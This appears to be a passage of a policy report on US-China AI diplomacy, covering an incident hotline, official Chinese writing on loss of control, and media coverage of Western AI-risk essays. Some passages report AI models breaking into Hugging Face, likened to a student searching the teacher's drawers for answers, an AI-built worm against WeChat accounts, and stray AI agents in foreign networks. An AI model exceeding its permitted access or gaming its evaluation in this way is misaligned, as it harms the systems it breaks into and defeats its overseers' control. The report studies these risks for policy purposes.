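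Scher and colleagues are also franker than the Chinese proponents about two countries leading the rest. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, and that some other country would catch up after perhaps a couple of years of a joint one. Other governments would therefore have to join. Their proposed treaty would be run by an executive council, starting with the United States and China, that would offer members security and access to computing and use sanctions against governments that refused. Cai Cuihong, who does not want a club of technological powers, could hardly accept this arrangement, and Sun Chenghao would find it hard to keep denying that he wants a "G2".

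The more modest Western proposals raise a different problem. CNAS suggests starting from American principles for military AI, which 54 other countries support. China is not one of them, so it would again be discussing a text that others had written. Graylin's proposal avoids this. He says the machines that synthesise dangerous proteins and viruses come from China or the United States, and wants the two countries to ensure that the machines block known dangerous sequences. Other countries would have no say, but the rule would place little burden on most of them.

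### One hotline, two justifications

Both governments have agreed in principle to a channel for AI incidents, after writers in each country argued for one. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) drew on the American-Soviet hotline of 1963 and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, and suggested that each country warn the other of major training runs. Elmgren and Koh set out a Washington version after the May summit, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and Xiao argued for a channel in September 2026.

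Xiao argues for talks because governments may mistake an AI failure for an attack, and she would start by naming contact points. Elmgren and Koh share her fear, but much of their argument concerns equipment and procedure. The existing military line, the Defense Telephone Link, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and the officers at either end lack the expertise to judge an AI failure. The two governments also lack shared definitions.

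Elmgren and Koh therefore want a channel that carries only technical facts. Participation would be voluntary, and staff would exchange routine messages so that an urgent one would not come as a shock. Civilians would run it. The American host could be the State Department, which already operates a nuclear risk reduction centre, with technical help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The Chinese hosts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. The argument for the channel in Washington is that it would cost little and give neither country an advantage.

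Neither side has answered the other's version in print, but their texts suggest what each would dislike. Xiao would probably object that a civilian channel leaves out the armed forces, where a misunderstanding is most dangerous and where her own centre has done most of its work. Elmgren and Koh also exclude incidents that are clearly hostile acts by a state. But Xiao fears an accident that the government it hits would mistake for a clearly hostile act, so Beijing could decide that the channel did not apply when it was most useful.

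Many Chinese officials have a deeper objection, which Xiao does not share but will have to answer at home. Freeman and McFarland write that Beijing regards hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" because they make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. By the same reasoning, American commanders might release more AI agents into Chinese networks if they knew they could explain a stray one within minutes. Beijing would rather first settle the causes of tension, including American policy on Taiwan.

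Elmgren and Koh would object first to Xiao's wish that both sides avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks, because they name Chinese demands for concessions as a key American worry. Her wish applies to the official dialogue, though, not to the contact points. Elmgren and Koh would also find her list of reportable events too broad. It includes unexpected behaviour by frontier models, which a laboratory may see every week, and newly found vulnerabilities. They would require a danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response. American companies would be especially unwilling to report software flaws, because since 2021 Chinese rules have required firms to report them to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft suspects that state hackers benefit.

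China's record with hotlines is poor, but there is one useful exception. In autumn 2020, Chinese commanders feared that Trump might attack before the American election, and they took a call in which General Mark Milley reassured them. In 2023, after the balloon incident, they refused to talk. These cases suggest that Beijing answers when it is frightened and wants reassurance, and refuses when it wants to show anger. An American AI agent that got into a Chinese power grid could produce either reaction. Freeman and McFarland favour Ruhl's idea of a text link that confirms receipt without a formal reply. This would give Xiao the early explanation she wants without obliging a Chinese duty officer to commit his government to anything.

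Both versions also assume that someone has the information to send. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in both countries do not give their governments the necessary information. They put the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for Britain's. China has no single specialised body. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American agencies with some relevant role and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or the diplomacy. Xiao calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap", so the two sides agree even on the diagnosis here.

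### Shared evidence and divided camps

The International AI Safety Report gives Chinese and Western writers a common list of dangers. Xiao uses its three categories and CICIR cites it. MacCarthy and Schonander's list and Elmgren and Koh's also consist mostly of misuse and malfunctions. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the report, told China Daily that its purpose was "to build a shared evidence base". It is useful in diplomacy partly because Chinese scholars can cite a danger without quoting an American company, and Americans can do so without quoting the Party. But it cannot settle which government should act first.

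Official documents also overlap on both the risks of AI and how to govern them, according to McGlynn and Ding (2025), who compared more than 40 Chinese and American documents on AI policy and corporate governance in their original languages. Reading the originals makes it less likely that translation created the agreement, but the terms themselves can be ambiguous. Kimmel points out that "secure and controllable" AI can mean AI that protects its users or AI that protects the state from foreign technology.

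People in each camp also disagree with one another. McGuire wants agreements that constrain Chinese AI and, modestly, American AI. Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reject both plans as too ambitious and do not even want shared norms. They are more cautious than Xiao, whose "negative lists" of forbidden cyber activities would be shared norms. Kimmel's former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two of the twelve subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks, who may know the technology better but have seen fewer negotiations fail, were more hopeful about nearly every subject.

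Some Chinese arguments are closer to American ones than to other Chinese ones. Cai's narrow list of high-risk subjects would suit MacCarthy and Schonander better than it suits Sun, who wants to add farming and flood forecasting. Zeng, who would put safety before superintelligence, has more in common with Scher than with Gao Wen. MIRI tries to build on this agreement by collecting Chinese statements that favour cooperation, including the 2023 appeal by China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, for people to keep the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments". But Zhang was asking for control over AI rather than a ban on building it, and most of the official statements support talks about control much better than they support MIRI's treaty.

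### Substance and audience

Some Western supporters of talks use the same argument in both countries. In April 2026 Karson Elmgren went to Shanghai and Beijing with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, to argue for cooperation on loss of control. Beall drew on both Confucian and Western ideas of restraint. The three write that they argued in both cities that neither country can manage AI's risks alone and that common cause "is not a concession". They later made the same argument to American readers.

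American arguments for talks stress strength and Chinese ones stress duty largely because they address different audiences. CNAS tells Trump that talks will make him look strong, while Fu Ying tells Chinese readers that talks befit a responsible major country. Bessent has come close to the Chinese wording. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said in November that the two countries should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side the sentences that the two governments published in September about the incident channel. They are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" and Beijing wrote "AI".

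Other differences don't depend on the audience. Washington wants to be free to tighten chip controls during the talks, while Xiao wants a pause before each round. A slowdown or freeze in AI development would affect the leader and the follower differently. Inspections would reveal more important information about a secretive laboratory than about one that already publishes its methods. Chu's argument about Chinese vulnerabilities is partly meant to persuade hawks, but if American delegates acted on it, Chinese delegates would be right to say less.

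The question of blame also has practical consequences, because the answer determines who should make the first gesture. In Shenzhen the presidents agreed to map out an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If the negotiators put AI talks in the same plan as trade and Taiwan, each government will find it easier to demand a gesture on one subject before it moves on another. It would then be very hard to keep the AI talks separate, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, especially since they already run through the trade negotiations.

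## Do the arguments express real concern, and have they moved policy?

Even a Chinese government that cared little about AI risk could find the proponents of talks useful, because talks with Washington bring other benefits. Sceptics therefore ask whether Chinese speakers mean what they say about the danger, and whether the proponents have changed policy. The two answers can differ, since Zeng Yi could be sincere but have no influence, and an official who thinks human extinction is a fantasy could borrow Zeng's language because it suits a summit.

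### The sceptics' case

One reason to doubt that the arguments express real concern is that they are often addressed to foreigners. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao published many of their detailed proposals in English, the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese scientists together with Western ones, and the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China abroad. A government that wanted to look responsible overseas without giving up much would welcome such activity.

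Beijing may also want talks for reasons other than concern about AI risk. Its delegates can use a meeting about *anquan* to press for relief from chip controls. Even if Washington concedes nothing, a meeting between a vice premier and the US Treasury secretary lets Beijing present China as America's equal.

Chris McGuire's doubts are milder. He thinks a country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits now, but VOA reported that he also thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build confidence.

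Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks many Western observers misread the word "safety". In 2025 he objected to a growing belief, which he found in the work of the Carnegie scholars Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, that Chinese and Western views of AI risk were converging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had stated this belief most strongly: "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville answered that the standards Chinese companies must meet put the Party's political security first. Sample test questions sold as a supplement to those standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

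He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and produced only a statement that the government works hard to protect every ethnic group's culture. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes and praised official ones. Zhipu regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings, yet its model denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

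These tests show that regulators enforce the political rules, but not that they ignore loss of control, since you can't tell from a chatbot's answer about Taiwan whether its developer checked that it could not copy itself. However, a company must file a public chatbot with the internet regulator and meet the content standards before launch, while the official guidance on loss of control is voluntary. This difference supports Colville, because a state's legal requirements are better evidence of its priorities than the risks it lists.

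Colville accepts that scientists and officials are right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks. He mentions that two scientists who contributed to the standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan, which he takes as evidence that the standards reflect how China mainly understands safety. But this also means that some of the same people work on both the standards and catastrophic risk, so their interest in catastrophic risk is not necessarily a front for censorship.

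Statements from the security services give Colville's argument more support. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that state security minister Chen Yixin named six principal risks from AI in his September essay, including a threat to the country's political regime. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), CICIR president Fu Xiaoqiang warned in late November, on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper *Study Times*, that deepfakes, cognitive manipulation and biased algorithms could damage social trust, change the public's emotional state and interfere with the state's decisions. His proposals included stronger central Party leadership over national security and a nationwide network that would use AI to detect threats in real time.

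Fu's institute, CICIR, had stressed loss of control in its May essay, which was about relations with Washington. The November article was about national security and addressed Party officials. Both were in Chinese, so the difference in emphasis isn't explained by one being for foreigners and the other for Chinese readers. CICIR's emphasis seems to depend on the occasion, which is a reason not to treat either text as its settled view.

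### What they tell Chinese readers

Zeng's warnings are no milder in Chinese than in English, which suggests they are not meant only to impress foreigners. His dialogue with the commentator Peng Fei ran in Chinese in the People's Daily on 9 January 2026, a month before China Daily published the English excerpts. On 4 July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct had always existed. The news site Guancha.cn reported the speech in Chinese, and the portal Sina used the remark about extinction as a headline.

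Huang Tiejun's early warnings were also in Chinese, and the Ditchley statement is, if anything, stronger in Chinese than in English. Fu Ying's record is mixed, because CISS's Chinese summary of her Paris remarks left out her most serious warning.

The case for negotiating with Washington is less evenly divided between Chinese and English publications. Cai Cuihong gave her conditions to Guancha.cn, and CISS translated Xiao's September article for Chinese readers, but Sun's longest list of topics and much of Xiao's work appeared first in English. The evidence that these scholars believe in the danger is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are trying hard to persuade the Chinese public to accept talks. They may not need to persuade the public if a few officials make the decision and the scholars can advise them privately.

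Chinese military researchers have also written about the dangers of AI, and few of them write to please Americans. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers and found many of the same fears that strategists at CISS and Fudan describe, including fears about vulnerable missiles, hurried decisions and commanders who trust software too much. The Bulgarian news site Actualno summarised the review in November 2026.

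The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed and thousands more in storage. This gap supports the Chinese strategists' claim that they worry about crisis stability, but it also explains why Beijing might refuse limits. A government that fears for its smaller arsenal has reason both to talk about accidents and to hide its forces. Chinese military institutes are also studying how AI could protect those forces, so they would probably resist any agreement that restricted AI in nuclear systems too broadly.

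Party publications disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. In June 2026 Red Flag Manuscripts (红旗文稿), a theory magazine, published an essay by Yang Jianlei, who wrote that panic about machines replacing humans was a misunderstanding caused by ignorance of the technology. He considered AI a tool without consciousness or moral responsibility, and thought confusion on this point could lead to "strategic misjudgment". On 10 September Guangming Online, the website of a Party newspaper, carried a Global Times report, with "doomsday warning" in the headline, on three Anthropic researchers' fears that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Three days later a Global Times editorial called Dario Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. A regular reader could have concluded that the danger might be real but that the best-known American proposal for dealing with it was a trick.

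### How Chinese media covered four Western essays

A researcher on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, studied more systematically what Chinese readers learn about AI risk. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyses 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years:

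- **"Situational Awareness"**, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for an American project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb.
- **"Superintelligence Strategy"**, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter one another from building superintelligence.
- **"AI 2027"**, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario of a race between the United States and China.
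- **"The Adolescence of Technology"**, by Amodei, surveys the risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

The researcher counted the articles on each essay, estimated their readership, and recorded whether they took a side and whether they mentioned competition between China and the United States. "Superintelligence Strategy" drew six articles and "Situational Awareness" 13, while the other two drew more than 20 each. Most articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The articles on each of the two most popular essays probably had over a million readers in total.

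About 85 per cent of the sources reported an essay's claims without endorsing or attacking them. Popular technology accounts on WeChat, such as AI Era (新智元), produced some of the best summaries, and one described Amodei as "gentle and elegant". State-affiliated media took less interest. The Paper, a state-owned news site, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

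The coverage mostly avoided discussing China. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned US-China competition, though it is central to all four essays. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027", whose plot is hard to retell without the race, but 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. One translator replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Party as a threat. The researcher thinks editors probably censored themselves without instructions, because the originals were freely accessible and some articles discussed China directly. Editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

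The study is good evidence that interest in these dangers is not staged for foreigners, because commercial outlets had no diplomatic reason to cover them. It is weaker evidence of belief, because a neutral summary does not show that its author agrees. The sample also covers only famous Western essays, so it can't show how much space editors gave to the same dangers when Chinese scientists described them. The omissions also matter for talks, because someone who first read about Amodei in January through these summaries would have learned about his fears but probably not that he regarded the Party as one of the dangers. That reader may have been shocked by his September essay.

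### The warning in *Qiushi*

*Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth") is the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the article and the reactions to it.

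Sheehan calls the *Qiushi* article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* regularly prints Xi's speeches, and its editors would be unlikely to publish a claim about human survival that the leadership found embarrassing. jacquesthibs points out that others may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The article does not call for slowing AI down.

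Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发 more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which could mean a few years of fast progress rather than the runaway self-improvement I. J. Good meant by an "intelligence explosion". The danger would arise differently under each reading, but the article warns of a threat to human survival under both.

The warning had appeared on the internet regulator's website before it reached *Qiushi*, the journal that officials study for the Party's thinking. After the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out, the website published an expert interpretation of it. According to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, the experts explained that one new principle was meant to guard against loss of control that threatened human survival, and they mentioned a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

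Official and semi-official writing over the following two weeks did not follow the journal's lead. Fu Xiaoqiang's article, which covered deepfakes and cognitive manipulation, came out ten days later. On 30 November the Global Times commentary *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* ridiculed a New York Times essay that had predicted a Chinese "freak-out" over AI and a clampdown on Chinese companies. It contrasted American alarm with a Chinese debate that it described as more "clear-eyed". Two days later, Gao Wen told the Hong Kong forum that development was paramount.

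Sheehan is probably right about the language and the cautious readers about policy. Party officials can now read in their own leading journal that AI could threaten human survival, but no ministry has announced a measure that follows from this. It is also unclear why the article appeared. Given its date, the editors may have been preparing officials for a summit at which Xi would discuss AI with Trump, much as CICIR seems to have done in May.

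### Have the scholars moved policy?

Some proponents have access to senior officials. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Zheng Nanning has briefed the Politburo. But officials do not necessarily take their advice. Gao also sits on a national advisory committee, and official policy is much closer to his position than to Zeng's wish to slow down.

The best evidence that the scientists influenced official wording is that they took the red lines of March 2024 to senior officials in Beijing, and six months later the first official framework contained a similarly worded warning about AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control.

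The drafters also said that AI might become self-aware, which suggests a Chinese source. The red lines do not mention self-awareness, and Western safety researchers usually consider it irrelevant, but Huang, in a 2021 paper, and the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Bo both warned about machine consciousness. However, self-aware machines are also common in science fiction, so the drafters could have got the idea there.

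The Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue agreed on human control of nuclear weapons months before Biden and Xi did, but that doesn't show the dialogue influenced their agreement. Washington was asking for the same thing, and Beijing could have agreed for that reason. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, said publicly that the United States would welcome a Chinese statement like the one Washington had already made. No official talks on the subject followed, according to Actualno, and Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did not mention the role of AI in nuclear weapons when they discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen.

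The incident channel looks like a clearer success for the proponents, though Xiao's article may not have prompted it. She called for emergency contact points on 3 September 2026, and the presidents agreed to open a channel about three weeks later. But Americans had been proposing hotlines since 2024, and officials would normally have started preparing a summit announcement before her article appeared. She may have pressed the idea privately for months, which can't be established from her article because an adviser with real influence would usually leave little public trace.

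AI incidents offer another explanation. Two articles published on *Qiushi*'s website before and after one incident describe different risks. On 19 July, two days after Xi compared AI to a fast horse, the site's commentator listed the risks as biased algorithms, "information cocoons" that trap people in a single point of view, and misuse of data. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 24 July the site published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026). Zhong began by saying that what humanity had long worried about had finally happened.

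Zhong compared the models to a student who climbs out of an examination hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. He then explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which, without malice, turns the whole earth into them. He concluded that a growing number of people regard loss of control as a "real" risk, that refusing to develop AI would be the wrong response, and that America's market-led policy was partly to blame.

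The two articles had different purposes, since the first praised a speech and the second discussed a break-in. Still, the hacking gave an editor a reason to publish an argument that Chinese scientists had been making for years. Zhong, writing on a Party website, cites foreigners on loss of control (Bostrom, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, with Yann LeCun as the doubter) rather than those scientists, though Chinese scholars may have helped to make such an article acceptable. Hinton had at least given his estimate, a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control, at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese technology press could also have brought these ideas to officials. The AI Frontiers study suggests that the press may influence policymakers, but it documents no case.

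Hacking also worries the security services directly, and officials can find it alarming without accepting any theory of superintelligence. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report, says that policymakers until recently worried more about deepfakes and child safety. It cites a small team in California that said it had used AI to build a "worm" able to compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, which much of daily life in China depends on.

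Summit diplomacy explains the timing of the talks better than scholars' arguments or incidents do. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and each time their staffs needed something to announce. An AI dialogue was much easier to offer than a concession on tariffs or Taiwan.

These explanations are compatible. Summits created a demand for announcements, incidents made AI risk an obvious subject, and Americans proposed some of the content. Scholars probably helped most by making the subject respectable beforehand and supplying terms that officials could use at short notice.

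### What each side should expect to see

Anyone involved can easily claim to be concerned, so actions that require a sacrifice are better tests of sincerity. The table compares what should follow if concern in Beijing is real with what should follow if the talks are mainly a tactic.

| Test | If the concern is real | If the talks are mainly a tactic | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
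| Warnings at home | Officials read about loss of control even when no summit is near | Warnings cluster before meetings with Americans | Mixed: Zeng in January and Zhong in July, but *Qiushi* three days before Shenzhen |
| Rules for developers | Binding tests for dangerous abilities, including in unreleased models | Binding rules cover mainly political content | Mostly the second, though a mandatory standard for AI agents is in preparation |
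| Chip controls | China attends even without relief | China makes relief a condition | China confirmed another round after new American restrictions |
| Chinese failures | Beijing reports accidents by Chinese models | Beijing discusses only American accidents | No public report by Beijing of a Chinese accident to Washington |

The sceptics have most trouble explaining why Beijing kept coming to talks without getting the relief on chips that they expect it to demand. They could reply that it came for status, or that it hopes for relief later. The evidence on rules is the hardest for the other side to explain. Zhipu shows why voluntary commitments may not be enough. Its chief executive signed the red line against AI that improves itself without people's express approval and participation, but the company now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Zhipu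 could still keep its word if people approve and supervise every step of that training, but no Chinese regulator is obliged to check.

The scholars' influence has to be tested separately from the government's sincerity, because even a sincere government might act for its own reasons. If the scholars matter, their more distinctive ideas should appear in official texts before Americans propose them. Xiao's negative lists of forbidden cyber activities and Liu Chong's graded responses would be easy to recognise, but neither government had adopted either by early December. If summits are the main reason for the talks, the talks should become rarer once the presidents stop meeting every two months.

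The first serious accident involving a Chinese model abroad would test whether the concern is real and whether the arguments have moved policy. If Beijing notified Washington early, it would be admitting a Chinese fault to a rival and giving the Americans information they could use against a Chinese company. A government that wanted only status or chips would have little reason to do this. Xiao and Liu have already suggested how such a notice could be given.
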